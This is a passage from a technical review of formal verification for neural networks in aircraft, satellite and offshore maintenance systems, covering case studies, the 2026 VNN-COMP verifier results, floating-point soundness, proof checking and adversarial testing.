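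The Collins team wanted stability and monotonicity to hold everywhere. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) replaced each global property with a set of local ones around the points of the test dataset. They treated this set as representative but left limiting the resulting error to future work.

Their method combines abstract interpretation with simulations that search for counterexamples, so some properties can remain undecided.

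Verification gets harder as δ grows because more neurons become unstable. In the small example, the input to the second neuron, v − u, is 2. It stays positive as long as δ is below 25%, so at 5% the network is linear throughout the region and one pass gives exact bounds. At 40%, v − u can also be negative, which makes the neuron unstable. Verification also gets harder as more readings change, since halving the range of each one gives 4 boxes for 2 readings and 65,536 for 16.

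EASA concludes that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of its certification objectives, but that the tools need to scale better. Its summary doesn't include run times or the number of properties the team proved, refuted or left undecided, so it is better evidence of the method's feasibility than of the estimator's performance.

Another option is to design an estimator that is easier to verify. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes a model that estimates a jet engine's remaining life from 13 numbers using 411 explicit rules. A solver could represent the rules exactly, and the model builds its outputs from cumulative sums to make them monotonic. Nobody has yet run a solver on it, so these properties are unproved. The paper argues that an unconstrained network with a million parameters does not allow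 this kind of proof. That seems too strong for local properties, since Airbus researchers proved some for a runway detector with about 17 million weights. The claim is more plausible for monotonicity over the whole domain.

### Aircraft stresses and the bow-tie tolerance

Airbus's surrogate neural network, which predicts structural stresses from loads, is also a maintenance tool. Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, explain that maintenance programmes often assume every aircraft in a fleet has had a similar history, and plan for the worst case. Predicting the stresses on each aircraft could avoid unnecessary maintenance. Airbus used to check the network's stability by trying random points around each test input, which was slow and incomplete.

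The stability property lets every load change by up to 5%. For each output i, the permitted change depends on the size of the original prediction:

- if |fᵢ(x)| ≤ 10: |fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 1
- if |fᵢ(x)| > 10: |fᵢ(x′) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ 0.05 × |fᵢ(x)|

On a graph, the permitted range looks like a bow tie, narrow in the middle and wider towards both ends. The fixed tolerance in the middle is necessary because a 5% tolerance would allow almost no change when the stress is near zero. But the permitted change drops at the threshold, from 1 for a prediction of 10 to 0.505 for a prediction of 10.1. Ducoffe and colleagues found nearly all the failures above 10, and this drop may be part of the reason.

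The requirement can also reject physically correct changes in stress. Suppose a stress is the difference between two loads of 100 and 60, which gives 40. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the true stress becomes 48. The tolerance is only 2, so even a perfect surrogate would fail. Some of the network's failures may therefore come from the requirement rather than from faults in the network. Ducoffe and colleagues suggest investigating looser limits.

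They tested five networks that differed only in their number of training epochs, or passes through the training data. They ran attacks, linear bounds and an exact solver in turn on the same 1,000 test points for each network. The solver checked in a single query whether any of the 81 outputs could leave its permitted range.

| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Points refuted by attacks | 442 | 448 |
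| Points proved by linear bounds | 554 | 529 |
| Points proved by the exact solver | 4 | 23 |
| Time with the exact solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |
| Time with linear bounds, then the solver | 267 s | 827 s |
| Time with attacks, then the solver | 19.8 s | 580 s |
| Time with all three | 16.6 s | 320 s |

For the 2-epoch network, linear bounds saved no time unless attacks were run first. Linear bounds can't refute a property, so the solver still had to find a counterexample for each of the 442 unstable points. On the 500-epoch network with all three methods, the solver took 307 of the 320 seconds to settle 23 points. Longer training made verification slower without making the network more stable.

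A point counts as unstable if even one of its 81 outputs leaves the permitted range, so a few sensitive outputs can make many points unstable. Ducoffe later reported that about 40% of the outputs were problematic, and tried two kinds of retraining. The first added disturbed inputs to the training data, with target outputs inside the permitted range. The second, certified training, computed guaranteed output bounds during training and penalised the network when they exceeded the tolerance. Ducoffe tried certified training on five problematic outputs, giving each its own network, and the attacks' success rate fell by 5% to 10% compared with the earlier models. Some retrained networks became stable but inaccurate, so engineers have to measure both.

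### Reaction wheels and the signal processing before the network

The satellite system that Longuet and colleagues studied records a reaction wheel's spin rate ω and its friction torque, and models the friction as

friction torque = d × sign(ω) + c × ω + noise.

The first term is dry friction from solid surfaces in the bearings, whose size d doesn't depend on speed. The second is viscous friction from the lubricant, which grows with speed. The system looks for four types of fault, A to D, each with three levels of urgency:

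1. It fits the formula to a short stretch of the recording and moves along. When the fit becomes poor, it records a sudden change in dry friction and starts a new interval.
2. It estimates both kinds of friction in each interval. The averages reveal faults A and B through simple thresholds.
3. It puts the changes in dry friction into two histograms. A rise followed by an equal fall counts towards fault C, and all other changes count towards fault D.
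4. Two small networks classify the histograms, one for fault C and one for fault D.

On the validation recordings, the system detected every fault of types C and D, but it was less reliable at classifying their urgency. It assigned about 19% of the middle-level D faults to the highest level.

A full proof would follow every disturbed version of a recording through all four steps. This is difficult because a tiny change in the recording can cause a large change in the histogram. Suppose the boundary between two bins is at 1 and the recording contains ten friction changes. If noise raises one of them from 0.99 to 1.01, a tenth of the histogram moves to the next bin. A small ε at the sensor therefore doesn't guarantee a small ε at the network's input.

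Longuet and colleagues instead worked from the histograms of ten disturbed copies of each recording. With uₖ and vₖ as the lowest and highest values in bin k, they checked

for all h with uₖ ≤ hₖ ≤ vₖ for every k: class of N(h) = original class

where N is the network. The solver Marabou, a later project by some of Reluplex's developers, searched this range for a histogram in each of the three wrong classes.

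Longuet and colleagues judged ten copies sufficient because adding more changed the range little but sharply increased the run time. For random noise, however, ten may be too few. If an eleventh copy is as likely as any other to have the highest or lowest value in a bin, the chance that it falls outside the range is up to 2/11, or 18%. Reducing that to 1% per bin would take 199 copies.

The range can also be too large, because it includes histograms in which every bin is high at once, even though relative frequencies must sum to 1. A counterexample therefore shows that the network is sensitive to a particular histogram, but not that a real recording could produce it. Requiring the values to sum to 1 would exclude some impossible histograms.

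The disturbances came from discussions with specialists in the field:

| Disturbance | What it represents | Effect on the classification |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Gaussian and Poisson noise | Random errors | Smallest for uniform noise, largest for Poisson noise |
| Linear trend | A sensor that slowly drifts | Little change |
| Missing data (0.1% to 50%) | Lost communication | Little change for most classes |
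| Amplitude scaling | All values too high or too low by the same percentage | Strong above 2% |

Scaling mostly changed the predicted urgency level, probably because it changes the size of every jump in friction, and larger jumps indicate a more urgent fault. When Longuet and colleagues counted only missed faults and false alarms, the networks were quite robust to scaling. Strong Poisson noise was more serious. In the worst case, the range around every recording of a fault contained a histogram that the network classified as fault-free.

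Longuet and colleagues also proved results for the fault C network that don't depend on the ten copies. They multiplied each bin's value by the bin's number and added the products. If this weighted sum is between 1.32 and 1.83 and every bin is within the limits seen for level 1, the network always chooses level 1. It always chooses level 3 if the sum is between 2.56 and 4.29 and every bin is within the limits seen for level 3. They found similar but more complicated conditions for "no fault C".

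These conditions exclude about 11% of the recorded level 1 histograms, 1.3% of those without fault C and none of those at level 3. Longuet and colleagues found no suitable conditions for level 2 or for any class of fault D. Where conditions exist, a program on the satellite could check each histogram against them in service with a few sums and comparisons. If a histogram meets them, the network's answer is the proven one, but the histogram could still misrepresent the wheel's condition.

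### Mooring lines on offshore platforms

Mooring lines hold a floating platform in position. In the Technip Energies case, networks detect when one has broken. Terrier (2023), in *No Trust without regulation!*, reports that verification of these networks covered their specification and robustness. The verification formally demonstrated the range in which the system operates safely, and showed that it withstands input disturbances realistic for its environment.

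This would be stronger evidence than robustness alone. But Terrier directs research programmes at CEA, which develops PyRAT. The account also omits the specification and the size of the disturbances, so an outside engineer can't tell whether "realistic" includes a severe storm or a failed sensor.

Terrier also notes that a simulator used to train a network can serve as the formal specification. This could suit mooring lines, since operators can simulate far more breaks than they are likely to record. The proof would then depend on how accurately the simulator represents the platform and the sea.

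### Turning sensor accuracy into a region

The bearing and stress studies define the input region as a percentage of the reading, which is convenient but doesn't always match how sensors behave. Suppose a vibration sensor measures up to 50 mm/s and is accurate to 1% of that range, or 0.5 mm/s. The possible error is 25% of a reading of 2 mm/s but only 1.25% of a reading of 40 mm/s. A region of 5% would be too small at 2 mm/s and unnecessarily large at 40 mm/s, and it would allow no error at a reading of zero.

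Random noise often has no strict upper limit, so engineers must decide how much of it to cover. With normally distributed noise, 99.7% of readings are within three standard deviations of the true value. But if a network reads 200 values with independent errors, all 200 are within that limit only about 58% of the time. Covering 99.9% of such inputs requires an ε of about 4.6 standard deviations, which makes the proof harder.

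Longuet and colleagues chose their disturbance sizes using the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the average power of the recording with that of the disturbance:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(power of the recording / power of the disturbance)

Scaling a recording by 2% gives a ratio of about 34 decibels, and scaling it by 10%, the strongest scaling tested, gives 20 decibels. The ratio is useful for comparing disturbances, but it doesn't limit the error in individual readings. In a recording of 10,000 values, one error of 100 units has the same power as an error of 1 unit in every value. A verifier needs either a separate limit on each reading or a formula for the whole disturbance.

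Such a formula can account for errors that are correlated. A badly calibrated sensor, for example, is usually wrong in the same direction from one reading to the next. In the bearing example, independent errors of 5% changed the estimate by up to 50 hours. If both readings are wrong by the same 5%, it changes by only 20 hours, and if both are 0.25 mm/s too high or too low, it changes by 10. Engineers can describe the combined error in reading k as

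x′ₖ = (1 + a)xₖ + b + ck + nₖ

where a is a scaling error, b a constant offset, c a drift and nₖ the remaining random noise. A verifier can add this formula as a layer in front of the network, as with brightness in runway images. If the random noise is negligible, 200 readings from one sensor then have only three free parameters.

This works directly only if the network reads raw sensor values. On the satellite, the network reads processed signals, and even the friction torque that enters the processing is an estimate derived from the motor's total torque. The region would have to cover the error in that estimate as well as the sensor error.

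Monitoring systems also make successive estimates from overlapping stretches of data. If each estimate uses the latest 20 readings, one faulty reading affects 20 estimates in a row, so averaging a few of them won't remove the error. Limiting how much the estimate can jump when a new reading arrives requires a separate property linking consecutive inputs, because proving that each estimate is stable on its own doesn't limit that jump.

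## The 2026 verification competition and whether a verifier's answer can be trusted

Each industrial study so far used one or two verifiers on a single problem. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), an annual contest that began in 2020, runs many tools on the same problems under the same limits. Its results show which networks current tools can handle. They also show how often tools give wrong answers, which matters more for certification than speed.

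### How the contest works

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. For example, a verifier might have 100 seconds to determine whether an image classifier's answer for one photograph stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 1/255. A benchmark is a set of related instances, whose time limits usually total at most six hours. In 2026 the main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. Six more benchmarks, which fewer than half of the participants had voted for, formed an extended track.

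The organisers run every tool on rented servers of equal cost. The networks are supplied as ONNX files and the properties as VNN-LIB files. Each VNN-LIB file specifies the counterexample the tool should look for. For instance, if the property is y ≤ 2.5, the file specifies an input that gives y > 2.5. The tool either returns such an input or reports that none exists, which amounts to a claim that the property is proved.

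A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scores zero. One wrong answer cancels 15 right ones, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. On each benchmark, the best tool gets 100 and the others get a proportion of that, so 18 instances about a large image classifier count as much as 1,080 about small text classifiers.

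### What the tools can settle

Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279 and PyRAT with 1,814. The three tools settled 94%, 92% and 79% of the instances. Almost a third of the instances involve the text classifiers, which have only about 4,000 parameters. Without those instances, α,β-CROWN settled 91% and PyRAT 71%.

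The shares vary widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bearing life (Collins) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 98.6% | 95.7% | 58.0% |
| Second Collins benchmark | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
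| Generated road images | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80.0% | 79.0% | 59.5% |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 55.0% |
| VGG-16 classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 80.0% | 48.9% | 2.2% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% | 55.5% | 35.0% |

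These shares include counterexamples as well as proofs. For the bearing networks, seven tools proved 45 properties and refuted the other 17. All six properties in the second Collins benchmark failed, so its 100% contains no proofs. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties either. The traffic-sign networks are binarised, meaning their weights or activations take only two values.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest road-image network has 68 million parameters, but only five inputs can vary, a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. VGG-16 is nearly 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet the tools settled more of its properties, partly because some of those properties let only one pixel change. The transformers have two or three layers, which makes them much smaller than transformers of practical size,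 and they classify about 60% of images correctly.

The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks exclude images that a quick linear-bound method could settle, so these figures understate what the tools can do on an average image. Another benchmark has unfiltered results. Its proposer trained six image classifiers in a way that makes proofs easier, then gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best network was both correct and provably robust on 66% of images at ε = 2/255 and on 35% at 8/255. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the best result was 28% at ε = 1/255. Only 5% of the 60,000 properties timed out, so much of the shortfall comes from the networks rather than the verifier, because they misclassify many images or are unstable around them.

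Two benchmarks resemble the tasks of a landing camera. In one, a camera indoors moves by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by about 0.00025 of a degree, and three tools settled 99 of the 100 instances. In the other, α,β-CROWN settled 92% of the properties of a cut-down version of YOLO, the object detector that Cohen and colleagues left for future work. These properties require the network to still detect the same object with enough confidence in at least one predicted box, but they don't require a minimum overlap with the true box.

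### What changed from 2025 to 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven tools on 16 main and nine extended benchmarks. The 2026 contest ranked 13 tools. α,β-CROWN came first and PyRAT third in both years. NeuralSAT came second in 2025, and second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, a new tool that two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

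The organisers also introduced version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, which has a formal grammar. The first version lacked a well-defined syntax, so every team wrote its own parser, and the tools accepted slightly different files. This matters for certification because a tool that misreads a property proves a different one. One new benchmark, available only in version 2.0, checks monotonicity on the ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50 properties.

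PyRAT ran on a server without a graphics processor in 2025 and on one with a graphics processor in 2026. Its protection against rounding errors doesn't work on graphics processors, so an engineer who needs that protection can't assume the same speed or success rate as in 2026.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives an idea of what engineers could achieve without specialist knowledge. It runs an adversarial attack and then computes linear bounds, with no branch and bound. It settled 46% of the instances, but about two thirds of its results were counterexamples.

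### How many answers were wrong

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer in the main track. The organisers also count a claimed violation as wrong if it lacks a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Accepted proofs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,028 | 0 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 0 |
| CORA | 878 | 1 |
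| ACT | 799 | 10 |
| nnenum | 683 | 58 |
| n2v | 632 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 14 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 2 |

Agate's high error total includes invalid counterexamples, which its developer traced to a late bug in the code that writes them out. Running the network on one of these inputs would have revealed the error. A false "proved" is harder to catch, and the published totals don't separate the two kinds of error. The ranking is also a poor guide to reliability. A benchmark score can't fall below zero, so NeuralSAT lost only that benchmark's points for its 86 wrong answers on the text classifiers, and it still came fourth.

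The results for SobolBox show that a verifier can have a low error count without being sound. SobolBox samples a network's outputs, uses optimisation to find more extreme ones, and reports "proved" if none of them breaks the property. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound, but the organisers accepted 204 of its proofs and recorded only two wrong answers. Most of the properties it "proved" do hold, so the contest couldn't distinguish its educated guesses from proofs.

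When tools disagree, the organisers accept "proved" unless the other tool produces a valid counterexample. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed if nobody finds a counterexample. For this reason, the best result on the vision transformers is uncertain. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, proved 123. ACT may have a much better method for transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong. We can't tell which from the benchmark, because its proposers had removed the images for which they could find counterexamples.

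Two other benchmarks contain instances with known answers. SAT ReLU turns 100 random logic puzzles, half of which have a solution, into networks. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. PyRAT settled 89 of the 100 SAT ReLU instances and 21 of the 60 SoundnessBench instances without an error. α,β-CROWN settled all 100 SAT ReLU instances and 59 of the 60 in SoundnessBench, where it gave its only wrong answer of the contest.

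PyRAT's record of 1,586 proofs without a known error is encouraging. But even if the contest had exposed every false proof, and had tested properties like those an aircraft maker needs to prove, the record would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 1 in 530 proofs are wrong. Certification also needs evidence about how the tool works.

### Exact proofs and rounded calculations

Even a verifier without bugs can be wrong about the network in service if, like most, it reasons about exact numbers. Take a network with one input x, between 0.5 and 1, which computes

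y = ReLU(x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216.

In exact arithmetic y equals x, so a verifier can prove that y > 0. A 32-bit floating-point number has only 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) it can represent only every second whole number. The processor rounds x + 2²⁴ back to 2²⁴, and y is 0 for every input in the range. With 64-bit numbers, y would be almost exactly x.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the result of rounded addition can also depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 is 1, but (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ is 0. A processor that adds many terms in parallel may change the order from one run to the next.

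Some verifiers use interval arithmetic and round every bound outwards so that their own rounding can't make a bound too tight, but the bounds can still exclude the result of adding in a different order. In the order that gives 1, every step is exact, so the interval is [1, 1] and excludes the 0 that the other order gives. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier can be sound for the exact network and unsound for the deployed one, and they knew of no verifier that is sound when the order varies at random. They also showed that someone who knows the deployment environment can build a network that passes verification and behaves differently in service. Verification is easier if the onboard program always adds in one known order or uses fixed-point arithmetic, which has a known limit on the rounding error.

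The gap seems to be small for ordinary networks. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that another team had formally verified and that calculates with exact fractions. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the margin between two classes can change as the input changes. If the margin at an input is larger than L × ε, no input within distance ε can change the class. Murray looked for inputs that the certifier had declared robust but that the 32-bit network classified differently after a small change.

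Such inputs existed for all three image classifiers, but only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the distances of practical interest for these classifiers, 0.141 to 0.3, the search found no false certificate for any ordinary test image. With 16-bit numbers, which some small processors use, the failures appeared at distances of up to 9 × 10⁻³. The problem also became serious when Murray altered the networks to enlarge their rounding errors. Their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but between 0.25% and 7.9% of the certificates were false. The certifier could not detect this because the networks were almost unchanged in exact arithmetic.

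Murray's remedy is to demand a larger margin:

margin > L × ε + d,

where d limits how far rounding can move the margin anywhere in the region. Suppose the margin is 0.5, L is 1.5 and ε is 0.3. The old condition needs a margin above 0.45, so the input passes. If rounding could shift the margin by 0.1, the new condition needs 0.55 and the input fails.

The new check takes milliseconds per input and rejected every certificate that the search had refuted. It loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the rounding error in a higher-precision run recovers most of them. ERAN, the only other public tool that Murray knew to be sound for rounded execution at this size, was more than ten times slower and lost most of its certificates on most of the models. However, Murray's certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks, and the theory excludes smooth activation functions such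 as the sigmoid.

### The 2026 rule for counterexamples

Rounding also makes it hard to decide whether a counterexample is valid. In earlier contests, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. For example, if a network computes y = x, the property that y ≥ 0 for all x between 0 and 1 is true. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, x = −0.00005 would count as a valid counterexample, so a tool that proved the property and a tool that refuted it could both be counted as correct.

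In 2026 an input submitted as a counterexample had to lie exactly within the stated region. The organisers then ran the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running networks, and compared the output with the property. If the output broke the property without any tolerance, it counted as proof of a violation, and any tool that had answered "proved" lost points. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the input still earned its 10 points, but the result could not count against other tools.

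This removes the contradiction, but exact and rounded arithmetic can still give different results. A tool that correctly proved y > 0 in exact arithmetic for the network with 16,777,216 would lose 150 points, because the reference program would return 0. For an engineer, this is arguably the right outcome, provided the aircraft's processor rounds the same way as the reference program.

### Verifying the code itself

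One way to close the gap is to verify the C program that runs on board. Software verifiers already model floating-point arithmetic, and engineers routinely use them on conventional programs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of how code can behave differently from exact arithmetic. The softsign function, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for an input of 15 and 0.93749994 for an input of about 15.000003. As Ducoffe noted, softsign is common in safety-critical implementations, and the braking-distance proofs rely on monotonicity. This decrease is too small to affect a landing, but a claim of strict monotonicity would be false for the onboard code.

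Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the tools answered 11% correctly and 3% wrongly, and gave no verdict on the rest. They solved 42% of the programs that contained only network layers, between 6% and 10% of the small whole networks, and 3% of the control networks with two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. A single tool solved all of that 3%.

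Nearly all the wrong answers were false alarms, but one tool, PeSCo, classified ten unsafe programs as safe. CBMC gave the most correct answers (371) and 121 false alarms. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones. Everyone who wrote the study helps develop ESBMC, though they ran it without changes.

Activation functions such as tanh also make verification harder, because the C standard doesn't specify exactly how its mathematical library rounds them. Giving the verifiers explicit code for these functions reduced false alarms in some tools but made others worse. A developer who plans to verify the code can avoid the problem by using ReLU.

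Known answers in an earlier version of the test set helped to reveal an error in ESBMC that was producing many false proofs. Once the developers had fixed it, ESBMC's wrong answers fell from 295 to zero. A new version of a verifier is not always better than the old one, however. ESBMC's correct answers have since risen from 162 in the 2024 version to 231 in 2025, with ten errors, and then fallen to 114 in 2026, with none.

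Manino and colleagues also translated properties from the neural network contest into C. Of 208 properties with a known violation, 206 still failed in the C version. This fits Murray's finding that rounding seldom matters for networks that nobody has tampered with, although here too an answer based on exact arithmetic was occasionally wrong for the actual program.

### Checking the verifier's rules

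ProveSound, the checker from Singh and colleagues, addresses a different source of error, an unsound rule for computing bounds. It replaces hand-written proofs, which require an expert and are easy to get wrong, with one automatic check per rule.

ProveSound can't read existing verifiers, so someone has to write the rules in ConstraintFlow. According to Singh and colleagues, the usual libraries are large programs in general-purpose languages, and checking them would first require separating the mathematics from the code. One of the libraries they name is auto_LiRPA, which α,β-CROWN uses to compute its bounds. Proving a rule sound in ConstraintFlow therefore doesn't show that auto_LiRPA is free of typing errors. The rules also use exact numbers, so rounding remains a separate problem.

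ACT includes a check that takes less computation. It runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the outputs lie within the computed bounds. An output outside them reveals an error in the verifier, but passing doesn't prove the verifier sound. ACT still gave ten wrong answers in the contest.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can also produce a written proof with each answer. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added this to Marabou, the solver that Longuet and colleagues used on satellite networks. The two-input network from the explanation of PyRAT shows the idea. It computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, and the property is y ≤ 2.5. The proof is a tree with one branch for each combination of signs:

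- If both neurons are active, y = 2x₁. Doubling x₁ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
- If only the first is active, y = x₁ + x₂. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
- If only the second is active, y = x₁ − x₂. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 1 gives y ≤ 2.
- If neither is active, y = 0.

Every branch rules out y > 2.5. The verifier had to find the tree and the right multiples of each inequality, but a checker only has to multiply, add and compare, and confirm that the branches cover all cases. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multiples exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution. If rounding has caused the verifier to report a false "proved", the check fails at one of the branches and the user gets a warning.

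The checker must also be correct. Isac and colleagues proposed simply trusting it, since it is short and needs no division. But Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers, and they argue that a checker should meet a higher standard than the verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) describes a replacement written in Imandra, an industrial programming language with a built-in prover. The checker's developers formally proved properties of the checker, as well as the mathematics it relies on.

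The main drawback of proofs is their size. A counterexample is one input, but a proof may need a branch for every split, and twenty successive splits can produce about a million branches. No known method keeps all such proofs short, and finding one would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open question in complexity theory. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac et al., 2025) adds that proofs take up a lot of memory and that the verifier has to switch off some of its optimisations to produce them.

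Elboher and colleagues propose proving the property on a smaller network instead, along with a second proof that the smaller network covers everything the original can do. Their method builds the smaller network by removing neurons and allowing for their possible effect. Suppose two neurons have outputs between 0.9 and 1.0 and between 0.95 and 1.05, and a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Together they contribute between 0.75 and 1.05, so the method can delete both and add that interval to the next neuron's input. If the proof fails because the intervals are too wide, the method restores some of the detail and tries again. The proposal combines Marabou with CORA, which finds the neurons to merge. Elboher and colleagues expected smaller proofs but had not yet measured them.

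VNN-COMP doesn't require verifiers to submit proofs with their answers. Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a longer-term goal. Results like ACT's on the transformers, which are now only claims, would then come with evidence.

### What tool qualification would require

To get certification credit for a robustness proof under DO-330, an aircraft maker can either qualify the verifier or have something trustworthy check its output.

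If the applicant qualifies the verifier, the evidence has to concern the version and settings the applicant will use. Contest results are only indirect evidence. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate version for reproducing its contest results and tells users to take the main version for everything else. Many teams also tune their tools to the benchmarks, which the organisers want to reduce. Benchmarks with known answers are more useful, because the applicant can rerun them on the exact version, settings and processor. Running a second verifier on the same properties also helps. On the bearing networks, seven tools agreed on every answer. Agreement is weaker evidence if the tools share code or methods. SuperSimple, for example, computes its bounds with the same library as α,β-CROWN.

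Checking the output shifts most of the burden to the checker, which is much smaller than a verifier and needs fewer changes as verifiers improve. It would also matter less who or what wrote the verifier. An AI system wrote Vibecheck's code in two months, and a reviewer has little evidence for trusting it other than that it gave no wrong answers in the contest. Murray also used generative AI, to develop a formal proof that the new robustness check is sound. The theorem prover Rocq checks every step of that proof, so a reviewer only has to examine the definitions, the assumptions and the statements of the theorems. The Python program that runs the check has no such proof, and an applicant would have to verify or qualify it separately.

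Neither route deals with rounding on the aircraft's own processor. As with conversion to 8-bit numbers, the applicant needs a limit on how far this rounding can shift the outputs, and the limit must be small enough to keep the proved margin positive. Murray's results suggest that most ordinary 32-bit networks would pass this check easily. The applicant would have to repeat it after changing the number format and, unless the limit allows for every order of addition, after changing the software library that does the arithmetic.

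## MLEAP and the Confiance.ai pipeline: combining proof with testing

Even a verifier that makes no mistakes leaves some properties undecided and can check only requirements that engineers can write as formulas. Manufacturers therefore need evidence besides proofs. Researchers in the French programme Confiance.ai proposed that evaluators use proof where feasible, then attack the network, then improve it. The MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval) project for EASA instead examined which kind of evidence suits which property. Supporters of statistical certification would rely mainly on sampling.

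### The Confiance.ai pipeline

Khedher, Awadid and colleagues (2024), in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, recommend three stages:

1. Try to prove that the network is robust for every input in the region.
2. If the network or its inputs are too large for a proof, attack it, which means searching for an input that makes it fail.
3. If the attacks succeed, change the network or its training to make it more robust.

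Two of the four researchers work at CEA, which develops PyRAT.

The formal stage can use abstract interpretation or an exact solver. Khedher and colleagues describe an encoding called Big-M, which turns a ReLU neuron into conditions that an optimisation solver can handle. For a neuron with input z and output a, engineers add a switch θ, which can only be 0 or 1, and a constant M larger than the size of any value z can take:

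- z − (1 − θ)M ≤ a ≤ z + (1 − θ)M
- a ≤ θM
- −(1 − θ)M ≤ z ≤ θM

When θ is 1, these conditions force a = z and z ≥ 0. When θ is 0, they force z ≤ 0 and a ≤ 0. The published list omits a ≥ 0, which must be added to get a = 0 in this second case, as ReLU requires. A needlessly large M slows the solver by making it search values the neuron can never take. MIPVerify therefore uses separate bounds for each neuron, which abstract interpretation can supply.

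Khedher and colleagues put proof first in their pipeline, but they advise starting with attacks, because a network that fails them needs improvement before anyone tries to prove it robust. On the Airbus stress predictor, running attacks first also more than halved the verification time for the network trained longest.

### What a failed attack shows

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a widely used attack that needs access to the network's weights. It works as follows:

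1. Start at the recorded input or at a random point in the region.
2. Calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each input would affect the error.
3. Move every input a short step in the direction that increases the error.
4. If this leaves the region, go back to the nearest point inside it. This is the projection.
5. Run the network. Stop if the output breaks the property, and otherwise return to step 2, up to a set number of rounds.

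PGD can succeed or fail on the two-input network from the explanation of PyRAT, which computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with both inputs between −1 and 1. Suppose an engineer wants to check whether y ≤ 1.5 always holds. It doesn't, because y can reach 2. PGD starts at (0.2, 0.1) with a step of 0.5. Both neurons are active there, so y = 2x₁ = 0.4 and PGD changes only x₁. The first step leads to (0.7, 0.1), where y is 1.4. The second leads to (1.2, 0.1), which the projection moves back to (1, 0.1), where y is 2. This is a counterexample.

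If PGD starts at (−0.5, 0.1), both neurons are inactive. The output and the gradient are both zero, so the attack never moves. A quarter of the input square is flat in this way. The chance that ten random starts all land in the flat part is about one in a million, but nobody knows how large the flat parts of an industrial network are.

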